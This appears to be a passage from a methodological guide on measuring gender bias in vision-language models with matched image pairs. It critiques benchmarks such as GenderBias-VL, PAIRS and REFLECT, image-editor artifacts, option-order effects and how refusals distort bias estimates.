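GenderBias-VL asks for the person's occupation and offers two options: the occupation in the generator's prompt, and a similar job in which the other gender is the majority, such as dental hygienist for dentist. To find these pairs, Xiao and colleagues used the labour statistics to sort occupations into male- and female-dominated ones. They then used CLIP to measure how similar two occupations were, averaging the similarity of their names and the similarity of their generated pictures. They set the cutoff at the score of the least similar of five familiar stereotyped pairs, and kept at most ten partners per occupation.

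This gave 486 occupation pairs, built from 85 male-dominated and 92 female-dominated occupations. The benchmark has at most 20 image pairs for each combination of gender and occupation, and 5,924 in total. It has 34,581 questions, each with a male and a female version. An image pair appears in about six questions on average, so the number of questions overstates the amount of independent evidence.

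The benchmark has three forms, which separate the effect of the picture from the effect of the wording:

| Test | What changes between the versions | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Combined | The picture and the wording | What is the male's (or female's) occupation? |
| Image only | The picture | What is the person's occupation? |
| Wording only | The wording, with the person greyed out in the picture | What is the male's (or female's) occupation? |

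The image-only test isolates the gender swap because only the picture indicates the person's gender, whereas in the combined test a model could ignore the face and respond to the word "female".

### What GenderBias-VL found in the models of 2024

The 2024 preprint tested 15 open models, GPT-4o and Gemini-Pro. Newer models have since replaced all of them. The version Xiao and colleagues published in the *International Journal of Computer Vision* in December 2025 covers 19 open models and again reports widespread bias. The table gives the preprint's results for six of the open models. Bias is the number of percentage points by which the probability of the right occupation changed with gender, ignoring the direction of the change and averaged over the occupation pairs.

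| Model | Accuracy, combined test | Bias, combined | Bias, image only | Bias, wording only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 78% | 6.5 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| InternLM-XComposer2 | 78% | 6.3 | 7.2 | 5.4 |
| InstructBLIP | 78% | 4.1 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Qwen-VL | 74% | 4.1 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| RLHF-V | 72% | 7.0 | 10.5 | 7.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 52% | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The average shift across all 15 models and three tests was small, at 3.1 points, but some occupation pairs had much larger shifts. The two largest in the combined test were 37 points for dentist and dental hygienist and 34 for chief executive and executive secretary. Most shifts followed the stereotype, and the direction and size of the bias for each occupation correlated with the actual share of men and women in it (0.68 on average, where 1 is a perfect correlation). One exception was financial manager, which InstructBLIP treated as the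 more masculine job in eight of its ten pairings, even though most financial managers in the United States are women.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that models become more biased as they become more capable, and that this is probably inevitable. Their figures only partly support the first claim. LLaVA-1.5-7B was barely better than chance, largely because it kept choosing the option in the same position, and a model that does this will rarely change its answer when the gender changes. Among the models that could do the task, InstructBLIP was as accurate as mPLUG-Owl2 but had about two-thirds of the bias, so accuracy and bias don't have to rise together.

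The image and wording tests gave similar results for the same occupations, with an average correlation of 0.77. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the language model, which does the reasoning whether the information comes as a picture or as words. When they tested the image encoders alone, the encoders' biases correlated only weakly with those of the full models (0.26). This favours their explanation over the possibility that each part of the model separately learned the same stereotypes from web pictures and web texts.

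The commercial models were tested only on the ten occupation pairs on which open models had been most biased. On these pairs, Gemini-Pro had almost three times the bias of GPT-4o. The results show that both models had some of the same biases, but not how biased either was on ordinary occupations.

For some of the most biased occupation pairs, the pictures may not show enough to tell which answer is correct. In the listed results, accuracy was 53% for lawyer and legal secretary and 58% for surgeon and surgical technologist. A model that called every man a lawyer and every woman a legal secretary would score 50%. The tested model might be ignoring good evidence in the picture, or the picture might show only someone in a suit beside some files. In the second case, it's still useful to know that the model guessed from gender, but it didn't misread a picture of a lawyer. Asking people to name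 the occupation from the same pictures would show which explanation is right.

### Is a small, hand-checked set good enough?

PAIRS avoids this problem because its scenes are deliberately ambiguous, but it is small. Xiao and colleagues argue that its size and loose evaluation limit its conclusions. They undercount it, though, describing it as 40 images of 10 scenes. Fraser and Kiritchenko report 200 images of 50 scenes, with 20 scenes about occupations, 20 about social status and 10 about possible crimes. Even so, the occupation scenes have only 80 images, or 40 male-female pairs.

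This test found a lean towards stereotyped jobs, based on three answers per picture, or 120 about men and 120 about women for each model. An answer scored 1 if it named the male-dominated job, −1 if it named the female-dominated one and 0 otherwise. In the scenes that stood out, the models tended to label a man with a headset a system administrator and a woman with one a receptionist, and to label a man standing in a restaurant the manager and a woman the server.

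The criticism of the dataset's size is fair for single scenes, and Fraser and Kiritchenko themselves warn that those results are not robust. The criticism is weaker against the overall finding, which was in the same direction in four models. A larger set would allow finer conclusions and make smaller biases detectable, but its pairs wouldn't necessarily be better.

They also concede that small differences between the pictures, including ones people can't see, may have affected the answers. They reply that if such differences increase a model's bias, that is a problem too. This is only partly convincing. Random differences would make a model inconsistent without favouring either gender. But if Midjourney gave the men slightly more expensive-looking restaurants, the model would seem to favour men when it was responding to the décor.

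### Rankings and free text

A large set of matched pictures can also be used to test models on tasks without a list of answers. Howard and colleagues first used *SocialCounterfactuals* on CLIP and five similar models. They gave each model a neutral text such as "a doctor", had it rank pictures from a pool that represented 12 race-gender groups equally, and looked at the top 12. Four models strongly favoured male doctors, while CLIP slightly favoured women.

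The choice of pictures affected some of these results. In the preliminary study, which generated pictures the same way but filtered them differently, SLIP favoured white male doctors. With the final dataset, it still favoured male doctors, but Indian ones instead of white ones.

The summary score for such rankings is the logarithm of the ratio between the most over-represented group's share and its fair share. CLIP averaged 1.02 on the occupations set aside for testing, so the most over-represented group typically appeared almost three times as often as it should have. However, 12 pictures drawn at random from 12 equally large groups would also average about 1.02, because random draws rarely spread evenly. The comparison is rough because versions of the same scene tend to rank close together, which lowers the score expected by chance. Still, CLIP's score alone is weak evidence of bias, while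 ALIP's 1.40 is harder to explain by chance.

Howard, Fraser and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals*, used the same pictures to study what models write. They ran five open models on every picture, with three random seeds for each prompt. For example, they asked the models to give five keywords describing the person, or to describe themselves as if they were the person shown. They collected over 57 million responses from these models, and another 78,000 per prompt from GPT-4o.

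Software scored each response's toxicity from 0 to 1, and the researchers took the difference between the highest and lowest scores within each set of pictures. For the keyword prompt and the sets that varied race and gender, this difference averaged 0.10 to 0.20 in the open models and 0.05 in GPT-4o. For BakLLaVA, the worst model, it was at least 0.30 in the worst tenth of cases.

Bias does not account for all of these differences. The open models chose their words partly at random, so even 12 responses to the same picture would have different scores. The gap between the highest and lowest scores also grows with the number of pictures. If the scores were just normally distributed noise, the gap would average 3.3 standard deviations for a set of 12 and 4.1 for a set of 30. This may partly explain why the 30-picture sets, which vary race and physical traits, had some of the largest differences.

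The pictures that drew the most toxic responses are better evidence, because noise would affect every group equally often. Black men and women are 2 of the 12 race-gender groups but accounted for 40 to 50% of these pictures. In the sets that vary body type, age and gender, obese people accounted for 60 to 80% of the pictures that drew the most toxic responses, although they appear in a fifth of all pictures in those sets.

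Gender affected the models' choice of words more clearly than their ratings. The models used words such as "rapper" and "jail" unusually often to describe Black men, and "bossy" and "sassy" to describe Black women. But when Howard and colleagues asked for a job-performance rating from 1 to 10, men and women of the same body type received similar ratings, while obese people received lower ones.

### Stereotypes that come from the generator

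The main objection to all these datasets is that the image generator is itself biased. How much this matters depends on whether a stereotype affects both versions of a picture or only one.

Howard and colleagues noticed that most of the computer programmers in their pictures wore glasses. If the man and the woman both wear them, the glasses can't explain why the model treats the two differently, though they do limit the result to programmers with glasses. But the generator also drew Indian, Asian and Middle Eastern "football players" playing soccer, and white, Black and Latino ones playing American football. Here swapping the race also changes the sport, and more filtering for the right race wouldn't remove this confound, because the race is correct in every picture.

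Gender swaps can go wrong in the same way. In the free-text study, InstructBLIP used the words "hoodie" and "shirtless" unusually often for Black men. Either the model misdescribed what the men were wearing, or the image generator had produced pictures in which they were dressed differently from everyone else. It's impossible to tell which from the list of words alone, so someone has to look at the pictures.

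Some stereotypes are so strong that the generator fails to produce one image of the pair. In the samples that Howard and colleagues inspected, Stable Diffusion failed to draw male midwives and male maids of any race, although it did draw female police officers. Filters are likely to remove such sets, so the benchmark loses the occupations that the generator associates most closely with one gender. A vision-language model trained on similar web data may well have its strongest biases about the same occupations, so the benchmark could understate those biases.

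Filtering with CLIP adds another bias. In the preliminary study, Howard and colleagues compared CLIP's gender labels with human ones on 1,138 pictures. CLIP recognised 99% of the women but 95% of the men, so a filter based on it would wrongly discard more pictures of men. The filter also favours people whose gender is obvious from their looks. Many vision-language models use CLIP as their image encoder, so the filter may keep the pictures in which these models can most easily recognise gender.

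Results on artificial pictures may not hold for real ones, so Howard and colleagues repeated their toxicity test on 4,934 real photographs. BakLLaVA again produced the most toxic text, and all five models produced the most toxic text about Black people. The photographs were not matched, so the sizes of the effects aren't comparable, but the pattern was evidently not just a product of artificial images. This test covered only race and toxicity, and the equivalent check for gender and occupation would need a separate set of photographs.

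A large generated set is most useful for finding where a model might be biased, because it can cover hundreds of occupations that nobody could photograph in matching pairs. Its size reduces random error, but not the error from a flaw that recurs in thousands of pictures. If the women's pictures consistently show more kitchen equipment, testing a million pairs will only measure the effect of that equipment more precisely. Before reporting a bias against women in a particular job, the tester should look through the pairs for that job and repeat the test with pictures from another source.

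### What newer generators change

The datasets above come from generators of 2022 and 2023. Current generators accept longer instructions and can start from an existing picture, so a tester can state what should stay the same. For example, Chen and colleagues used an editing prompt for their face swaps that lists the background, camera angle, pose, clothing, expression and approximate age.

*GeoBiaset* (2026), which tests whether the person in a photo affects a model's guess at where it was taken, has 28 versions of each scene, covering seven races and four combinations of gender and attire. Varying attire separately from gender improves on the older sets because it can show whether the model responds to the clothes. The editor was instructed to keep the lighting and background, but the examples come with a warning that the background and the composition of the person may still vary. The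 prompt also includes "Make the person pretty". People use "pretty" more often for women, so the edit may not have the same effect on both genders.

Newer generators still show stereotypes. *EmergencyBias* (2026) asked seven of them, including GPT-Image-1.5 and FLUX.2-pro, for emergency scenes without specifying who should appear. All seven produced skewed groups of people, and the skew was larger for gender than for age or skin tone. A tester who specifies the gender avoids this skew, but a generator that associates a scene with men may still draw the female version less reliably or fill in different details around her.

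*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) encountered a similar problem in work unrelated to gender. It used Google's Gemini to edit pictures so that they showed unfamiliar things, such as animals with the wrong number of legs, and the rejected edits were consistent with the generator returning to what is familiar. Because editing leaves traces, the study also had Gemini redraw the original pictures without changing what they showed, so that both the originals and the edited versions came from the same generator.

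A tester who starts with a picture of a male dentist can have the image editor redraw him once as a man and once as a woman, then compare the two outputs. Any general loss of sharpness or change of style should then affect both versions. This method won't remove differences that arise only when the editor draws a woman, such as a new necklace or a tidier desk.

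## Editing real photographs and checking that only gender changed

Starting from real photographs avoids the stereotypes that an image generator adds when it invents a whole scene. But real photos contain stereotypes too, because men and women tend to appear in different surroundings. Editing one photo into a male and a female version keeps the surroundings the same, provided the editor changes only what the tester asked it to.

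### What unedited photos measure

A search method that uses no gender information can still look biased on unedited photos. Smith, Farinha and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Balancing the Picture* using COCO, a large collection of captioned everyday photos. They replaced words such as "man" and "woman" in the captions with "person", then ranked the photos by how well the words in their captions matched a query. Their bias score is 0 when the top 25 results contain men and women in the same proportions as the whole collection. The word-matching method scored 0.29, CLIP scored 0.28, and a random ranking scored 0.15.

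Using equal numbers of men and women hardly helped, as the scores only fell to 0.25, 0.24 and 0.14. The men were more often playing sports and the women more often in kitchens, so a query about sport would still return mostly men.

Hirota and colleagues explain the problem with a small causal diagram. One arrow runs directly from the person's gender to the model's answer, and this is the effect a tester wants to measure. A second route runs from gender to the other features of the photo, such as objects and background, and from those features to the answer. With g for gender, b for the other features and o for the answer:

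$$p(o \mid g) = \sum_b p(o \mid g, b)\, p(b \mid g)$$

The first factor on the right is how often the model gives answer o when it is shown a person of gender g in setting b. The second is how often people of that gender appear in that setting. Two groups of photos can differ in both factors, but the images in a good pair share the same setting, so only the first factor can differ.

To find out how much the second route matters, Hirota and colleagues used four photo sets: COCO-gender, FACET, MIAP and PHASE. Their classifiers could often guess a person's gender from a list of objects. They also beat chance when the person was blacked out (58 to 66% correct) and when the whole photo was reduced to 64 blocks of colour (56 to 68%). Brightness alone was almost useless on three of the four sets.

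The researchers then altered these features and measured the models' bias again. They shifted the colours, changed the brightness, blurred the background, or blacked out 10 to 30% of the objects, always leaving the people in place. Viewers who checked samples of the most heavily altered photos agreed with the original gender labels at least 99.5% of the time.

For models that answer in text, the bias score was the share of "yes" answers for men minus the share for women, across 81 questions such as whether the person was selfish or would be suited to teaching. For models like CLIP, the score measured how far the 1,000 top-ranked photos for a prompt such as "a photo of a doctor" were from an even split between men and women. Blacking out 10% of the objects changed the score by an average of 20.1% for LLaVA-OneVision, which answers in text, and 16.6% for one version of CLIP. Slightly blurring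 the background changed one model's score by 175%.

### How much of the measured bias comes from the surroundings?

Hirota and colleagues' results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that these benchmarks measure responses to the surroundings rather than gender bias. The percentage changes are large partly because the original scores were small. On COCO-gender, LLaVA-OneVision answered "yes" 1.13 percentage points more often for women, and blacking out 10% of the objects raised this gap to 1.48 points, an increase of 31% but only about a third of a point.

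Hiding a person's surroundings could lower or raise the measured bias. For the five models like CLIP, blacking out 10% of the objects lowered the bias score in all 20 combinations of model and photo set, but slightly blurring the background raised it in all 20. A plausible explanation is that the objects added to the measured bias, while a sharp background reduced the person's influence on the models' output. Unedited photos can therefore make a model look more or less biased than it is.

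The alterations also changed which models looked least biased. On FACET, Qwen2-VL went from the least biased of five models to the second most biased when 30% of the objects were hidden. But the three lowest original scores were 0.65, 0.68 and 0.72 points, so those three models were nearly tied before the alteration.

Hirota and colleagues consider it infeasible to remove every confound, so they recommend reporting each bias score together with its sensitivity to such alterations. They would put more trust in a model whose score is 0.05 and changes by 10% than in one whose score is 0.03 and changes by 50%. But a 50% change in either direction leaves the second score between 0.015 and 0.045, while a 10% change leaves the first between 0.045 and 0.055, so the second is less certain but never higher. Reporting sensitivity is still worthwhile, preferably in percentage points, though it can only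 show that there may be a confound and doesn't remove it.

*Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (2022) also found that gender could still be predicted when various parts of a photo were hidden. It argues that trying to control for every difference is futile and urges researchers to decide which differences are acceptable. A tester who edits photos has to make that decision, because the instructions to the editor must state what may change.

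### Editing only the face

Smith and colleagues were early users of this approach. They took COCO photos of one person, cut out the rectangle around the person, and used InstructPix2Pix to make a male and a female version of it. They then put each version back into the photo. Editing the whole photo had given worse pictures, with more invented content. Their method guarantees an identical background outside the rectangle, but the clothes inside it can change.

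Chen and colleagues confined the edits to the face when they made FOCUS, the picture set behind their benchmark REFLECT:

1. They chose 48 photos by hand, eight each of chief executives, doctors, cooks, nurses, teachers and lawyers. Each photo shows a clearly visible face in a realistic workplace.
2. They gave every photo to Nano Banana Pro, Google's image editor, ten times with the same prompt. Only the target group changed, covering five races and two genders.
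3. They left out the original photos, so every picture in the set has been through the editor.

The 480 pictures form 240 pairs of a man and a woman of the same race, but they come from only 48 scenes, which limits how far the results apply to other photos.

### Checking the edits

Chen and colleagues first checked whether the changes stayed inside the face. They used software to locate the face, then measured how much the versions of a photo differed inside and outside it. The average difference was 0.141 inside and 0.022 outside.

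This shows that the editor didn't redraw the background, but an average over a large area can hide a change in a small one. If the face fills 10% of the picture, these figures imply more total change outside it (0.9 × 0.022 = 0.020) than inside it (0.1 × 0.141 = 0.014). Much of the change outside the face may be colour variation too faint to notice. But a new earring or a missing name badge would also barely affect the average, so the tester needs to see where the differences are as well.

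Next, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o identify the race and gender of the person in a subset of the pictures. It named the intended gender every time and the intended race 97.9% of the time. They don't give the size of the subset, which matters because finding no gender errors in 50 pictures is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 6%, while finding none in 480 would put the rate below 1%. Human viewers would be a better check than GPT-4o, since the label is supposed to describe what a person would see.

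The third check used a vision-language model to label every facial expression as smiling, neutral or serious, with two wordings of the question. In 12.1% of the versions, the expression differed from the most common one for that photo. A changed expression matters most when the question is whom the user would feel comfortable approaching, because a smile could easily decide the answer. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated that comparison without the versions whose expression differed. The groups kept almost the same order (rank correlation 0.94), although their win rates moved by about 7 percentage points on average.

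The paper doesn't report whether the changed expressions were more common among the women. If they were all in the female versions, about 24% of those images would be affected and none of the male ones. The repeated comparison makes it unlikely that obvious smiles explain the result, but three categories are too coarse to detect a slightly warmer expression.

These checks don't cover apparent age. The prompt included an instruction to preserve it, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it may have changed anyway. If the women looked five years younger than the men, a model could give them lower salaries because of their apparent age. A simple check is to ask people to estimate the age in each version without seeing the other.

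### When the face and body don't match

Editing only the face can put a man's face on a body that still looks like a woman's. Chen and colleagues tested whether this mismatch affected the salary estimates in their multiple-choice task. Across all pictures, the average estimate was 12.9% higher for men than for women. The gap was 11.2% in pictures where the face had the same apparent gender as the person in the source photo, and 14.8% in the others. They conclude that mismatched faces and bodies were not the main cause of the gap.

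That conclusion may be right, but this comparison can't establish it. Each person in the matched pictures has the same gender as in the original photo, so the men and women appear in different scenes and clothes. Editing was meant to solve that problem.

A simple model shows what happens. Let f be the effect of a male face on the estimate, and let d be how much higher the estimates are for scenes that originally showed men. Suppose also that a mismatch lowers every estimate by m. Then:

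$$\text{matched gap} = f + d, \qquad \text{mismatched gap} = (f - m) - (d - m) = f - d$$

The penalty m drops out of both equations, because it applies to neither gender in the matched pictures and to both in the mismatched ones. The reported figures give f = 0.130 and d = −0.018. Under this model, the difference between 0.112 and 0.148 comes from the scenes and doesn't measure the effect of the mismatch.

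A better test compares the man and the woman made from the same photo, separately for photos that originally showed men and photos that originally showed women. The gap between them is f + m in the first group, where only the women are mismatched, and f − m in the second, where only the men are. Half the difference between the two gaps estimates the penalty, m, and their average estimates the effect of the face, f. The penalty cancels out of the average only if both groups have equal weight, which is a good reason to collect equal numbers of each kind of photo.

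### Edited photos compared with photos from the web

If the surroundings inflate the measured bias, controlling them should reduce it. Chen and colleagues tested this by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro the same questions about the FOCUS images and about an uncontrolled set from *VisBias* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2025). That set has 700 photos from Google Images, ten for each combination of two genders, five races and seven occupations.

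The comparison uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence to measure how far the answers about one gender are from the answers about everyone. The divergence ranges from 0, when both sets contain the same answers in the same proportions, to 1, when they have no answers in common. The table gives the results in thousandths.

| Question | Gender | Web photos | Edited photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | Women | 7.5 | 4.2 |
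| Salary | Men | 11.7 | 4.7 |
| Education | Women | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| Education | Men | 7.0 | 0.8 |

All four divergences are smaller for the edited photos than for the web photos, by a factor of about two for salary and five or more for education, as one would expect if men and women in the web photos differed in clothes, setting or apparent seniority.

Other differences between the two sets could have contributed. They share five occupations, but the web photos add basketball players and firefighters, while FOCUS adds teachers. The basketball players are a particular problem because some of them are famous. When Huang and colleagues had an earlier Gemini model describe the photos, the words it used unusually often for some groups included "nba" and the surnames of two basketball stars, Embiid and Nowitzki. If a model recognises a star from his face or shirt and gives him a high salary, it is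 relying on who he is rather than on his gender.

Racial differences don't follow the same pattern. On education, the divergence was larger in the edited photos than in the web photos for Black people (4.9 versus 2.5), as well as for Latino and Middle Eastern people. Uncontrolled surroundings can evidently hide a difference as well as create one. A cleaner comparison would use the same occupations in both sets and leave out anyone famous.

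### What editors change without being asked

Even with a careful prompt, an editing model can change things it wasn't asked to change. In *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing*, Nair, Pandit and Kerner (2026) gave six models photos of celebrities and instructions to change the hair, accessories or direction of the head. The models made an average of about 25 unrequested changes per 100 instructions. Flux-Dev performed poorly and raised that average, but the averages for the other models ranged from 14 to 28. When asked for a bob, for example, several models also straightened the hair or turned it brown.

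These rates are approximate. A Gemini model identified the changes, and it agreed with human labels only about 80% of the time, so some of the changes it reported were probably mistakes. It also tracked only hair, facial hair, hats, glasses and head position, so an altered collar or background didn't count.

Nearly all the editors made more unrequested changes to men than to women, especially to dark-skinned men. Turning men into women may therefore cause more unrequested changes than the reverse, so the tester should examine the two directions separately. Most editors also lost some of the person's likeness over four successive edits, so it is safer to make both versions directly from the source photo than to make the female version from an already edited male one.

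Skin colour can change as well. In *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026) used three open editors to alter 84 portraits according to 20 prompts, such as presenting the person as a senior executive or a cleaner, which produced 5,040 images. None of the prompts mentioned race, skin tone or gender. Depending on the editor, 62 to 71% of the results had lighter skin than the original. The share was 72 to 75% for portraits of Indian and Black people and 44% for portraits of white people.

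AI models made these judgements, and human raters saw a weaker effect. Both rated a sample of 500 pictures on a five-point scale, where 3 means no change and higher scores mean lighter skin. The three editors' average scores were 3.46 to 3.64 from the AI models and 3.18 to 3.22 from people. The human raters also found that skin lightening differed by race, but the percentages may overstate how often a viewer would notice it.

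If the editor lightened skin equally in both versions, the change wouldn't bias a gender comparison. This is another reason to put both versions through the editor, as Chen and colleagues did.

The editing prompt shouldn't name the person's occupation. Seo and colleagues also tested two of the editors with occupation prompts and paired portraits of a man and a woman. The results shifted towards the job's stereotypical gender in 84% of cases with one editor and 86% with the other. A prompt such as "make this nurse a man" may therefore work less well than "make this person a man". The FOCUS prompt avoids the problem because it describes only the target group and what must stay the same.

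Adding more restrictions to a prompt can weaken the requested edit. Seo and colleagues found that describing the person's features in detail reduced unwanted changes of race, by as much as 1.48 points on a five-point scale for Black people, but also weakened the requested edits by 0.43 points on average. In a gender swap, a prompt that puts too much emphasis on preserving the face may produce a woman who still looks like the original man.

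Trying a second editor can reveal whether a result depends on the first one's habits. Chen and colleagues remade 120 of their pictures, from 12 source photos, with OpenAI's gpt-5-image. They then compared the direction of the gender gap in each occupation for three models:

| Model | Salary: same direction | Education: same direction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% |
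| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 50% | 100% |

Two unrelated sets of results would agree about half the time. Chen and colleagues put more weight on the divergences, which differed between editors by no more than 0.074 on average. But every gender divergence in their main results is below 0.01, so a difference of 0.074 is large by comparison. With only two source photos per occupation, much of the disagreement may be noise. The test was too small to show whether the editor matters.

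### Should the hair and clothes change too?

Editing only the face best isolates the effect of the face, but it can produce an odd picture, such as a bearded man in a blouse and a necklace. The model might respond to the oddness, or it might infer the person's gender from the clothes. Changing the hair and clothes as well makes the person look natural, but it also changes cues to income and status.

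Suppose that a model estimates these salaries for four versions of one photo:

| | Suit | Cardigan |
|---|---|---|
| Man's face | $70,000 | $60,000 |
| Woman's face | $66,000 | $56,000 |

Changing only the face lowers the estimate by $4,000. Changing a man in a suit into a woman in a cardigan lowers it by $14,000, and $10,000 of that comes from the clothes. A tester who made only the man in the suit and the woman in the cardigan would report a gender effect more than three times its actual size. Showing the man and the woman in both outfits separates the two effects, but takes twice as many pictures and answers.

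The larger figure may still be meaningful, since a model that penalises cardigans will disadvantage women in any profession where women wear cardigans more often than men. But the tester should report it as the combined effect of face and outfit. The tester should also base the clothes on evidence of what people in that job wear, because an editor left to choose may pick stereotypical ones.

Hair is harder to classify. Chen and colleagues let it change only where necessary, so only some of their pairs differ in hair. In a pilot with men, women and androgynous faces, they banned changes to hair, makeup, facial hair and accessories, and the salary gap between men and women was then not clearly different from zero. The pilot had only 12 source photos, too few to show that hair explains the gap in the main results, but it does show that the stricter rule is workable.

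The dilemma is easiest to avoid when choosing the source photos. Scrubs, chef's whites and high-visibility jackets look much the same on men and women, and a surgical cap or a hard hat hides most of the hair, so a face-only edit is unlikely to look odd. But using only such photos leaves out many office jobs, where clothes differ more between men and women. For those jobs, the four-version design is worth the extra work.

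### Accepting or rejecting a pair

Testers should expect to discard many edited pictures. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, 89% of the edits that changed an object's colour passed inspection, but only 36% of those that changed a number of things did. At the lower rate, getting 500 usable pictures would take almost 1,400 attempts. A short trial with the actual photos will give a better estimate for gender swaps.

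The tester should set the rules for rejecting image pairs before showing the model any pictures, because it is tempting to find fault with pairs that give an unwelcome result. The limits below are judgement calls and can be stricter.

1. **Look for obvious damage.** Reject pictures with a distorted face or hands, an extra person or garbled text.
2. **Show each version on its own to three people.** Ask for the person's apparent gender, age and expression, and let nobody see both versions. Reject the pair if most viewers don't see the intended gender, if the average age estimates differ by more than five years, or if one person is smiling and the other isn't.
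3. **Compare the two versions directly.** Switch back and forth between them at the same size, and use software to highlight the differences. Reject the pair if an object, garment, piece of jewellery or skin tone has changed without permission.
4. **Cover both faces and answer the test question.** Reject the pair if the right answer is different, or if the evidence for it is harder to see in one version. A name badge that is legible only on the man would make the question easier for him.
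5. **Ask whether either picture looks odd.** Two equally odd pictures may be usable, but a natural man and an odd woman are not.
6. **Discard or remake both versions if either fails.** Keeping the good half would leave different scenes for men and women.
7. **Count the rejections by occupation and by the gender in the source photo.** If most of the male nurses fail, the accepted pairs no longer represent nurses well, and the report should say so.
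8. **Test the finished set for leftover clues.** Cover everything that the editor was allowed to change, show people one version of each photo, and have them guess whether it is the male or the female one. Each photo should contribute its male version to half of the viewers and its female version to the other half. With 100 independent guesses, chance alone will usually give between 40 and 60 correct answers. A higher score means that something outside the permitted area still reveals the gender, and the tester should find it before collecting any answers.

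## Collecting the answers: option order, refusals and repeated runs

Even with flawless image pairs, problems in collecting the answers can make the result misleading by creating a gender difference or hiding one. A model may tend to choose an option because of its position, or decline to answer more often about women than about men.

### Option order

In GenderBias-VL, the correct occupation is option A in every question, so Xiao and colleagues also ran the benchmark with the two options swapped. The swap changed LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy by 95.66 percentage points. Its average accuracy was 52%, so it must have been right almost 100% of the time in one order and about 4% of the time in the other, which means it chose the same letter almost regardless of the picture.

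Yet its measured bias was only 1.85 points, one of the lower figures in the benchmark. A small calculation shows how a preference for one letter can hide bias. Let p be the probability that a model picks "chief executive" over "executive secretary". Suppose that a picture of a man raises the log-odds of that answer, log(p/(1 − p)), by 0.5, and that a picture of a woman lowers them by 0.5. With no preference between letters, p is 62% for the man and 38% for the woman, a gap of 24 points. Now add a strong preference for the letter A, worth 5 on the same scale:

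| | Man | Woman | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference for a letter | 62.2% | 37.8% | 24.5 points |
| Prefers A, "chief executive" is A | 99.6% | 98.9% | 0.7 points |
| Prefers A, "chief executive" is B | 1.1% | 0.4% | 0.7 points |

The model associates the job with men equally strongly in all three rows, but its preference for A means that gender can hardly change the answer. Asking in both orders reveals the problem, because accuracy drops sharply in one of them. Averaging the two orders doesn't solve it, since the gap is 0.7 points in both. If the tester can see the model's probabilities, comparing log-odds is better, because the difference between the man and the woman is 1 in every row. Otherwise, the tester can only conclude that the test could not measure this model's bias.

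The results for other models fit this explanation:

| Model | Change in accuracy when the options swap | Measured bias |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 96 points | 1.9 points |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 81 | 2.9 |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 71 | 4.2 |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 60 | 3.3 |
| InternLM-XComposer2 | 9 | 6.3 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 9 | 6.5 |

Across all 15 open models, the five whose accuracy changed by less than 25 points had an average bias of 5.6 points. The other ten, whose accuracy all changed by more than 50 points, averaged 2.3. Xiao and colleagues conjecture from the LLaVA models that a larger language model, more training data and training on human feedback each increase bias. But each of these changes also came with a weaker preference for one letter, which could have revealed bias that was already there.

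Newer models seem much less sensitive to order. In REFLECT's forced-choice task, the models saw every pair in both orders. Chen and colleagues discarded 19.2% of the 6,480 comparisons, but 87.3% of the discards were refusals, so inconsistent choices affected only about 2.4% of all comparisons.

In a check for position bias, the models chose the picture shown first in 92 of 180 answers (51%) across both orders. A sample this small can't rule out a preference of several percentage points. The rate was 70% in one order and 32% in the other, because the pictures the models preferred tended to come first in one order and second in the other. A tester who used only one order could have mistaken that preference for a strong position bias.

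Discarding inconsistent choices can overstate a model's preference, because it removes the cases in which the model has no clear one. Suppose that in 100 comparisons between a man and a woman, a model consistently picks the man in 30 and the woman in 10, and chooses by position in the other 60. The man wins 75% of the consistent choices. If the other 60 count as ties, each worth half a win, he wins 60% overall. REFLECT had so few inconsistent choices that counting them as ties would hardly have changed its results, but for an order-sensitive model the tester should report both figures.

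When the model sees one picture at a time, both versions of the picture need the same option order. If software shuffles the options separately for each version, an order effect will look like a response to gender. With more than two options, the tester can rotate them so that each answer appears equally often in each position.

### Refusals

Many models decline to guess a stranger's job or character from a photo. For *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026) drew 300 prompts at random from each of four bias benchmarks and had people check every reply. The table gives the percentage of replies they counted as refusals for five models released in 2025. PAIRS is the benchmark with the doctor-or-nurse scene.

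| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemma3-27B | InternVL3.5-38B | Qwen2.5-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBBench | 83 | 100 | 80 | 80 | 90 |
| ModScan | 49 | 98 | 61 | 63 | 94 |
| VLA-gender | 97 | 98 | 86 | 71 | 90 |
| PAIRS | 52 | 81 | 41 | 61 | 35 |

These rates include replies such as "Unsure", which Hirota and colleagues class as refusals because they can't be used to compare groups. But for a scene like the one with scrubs, "unsure" is a correct answer, so the tester should record it separately from a refusal to answer. A model that answers "unsure" for the man and "nurse" for the woman has changed its answer, and dropping the pair would hide that change.

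Refusals distort the results most when they depend on both the person's gender and the answer the model would otherwise have given. Suppose a model would call 50 of 100 men managers and the rest secretaries, but only 30 of 100 women managers and the other 70 secretaries. It has also learned to avoid calling women secretaries, which can cause offence, so it refuses to answer for 40 of those 70. Of the 60 women it still labels, it calls 30 managers. That is 50%, the same as for the men, so the 20-point gap disappears from the data.

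Refusals can also create a gap between men and women. If the model would call half of each group managers, but refuses in 25 of the 50 cases where it would have called a woman a secretary, it calls 50 of the remaining 75 women managers. That is 67% of women compared with 50% of men, so the model seems to favour women by 17 points.

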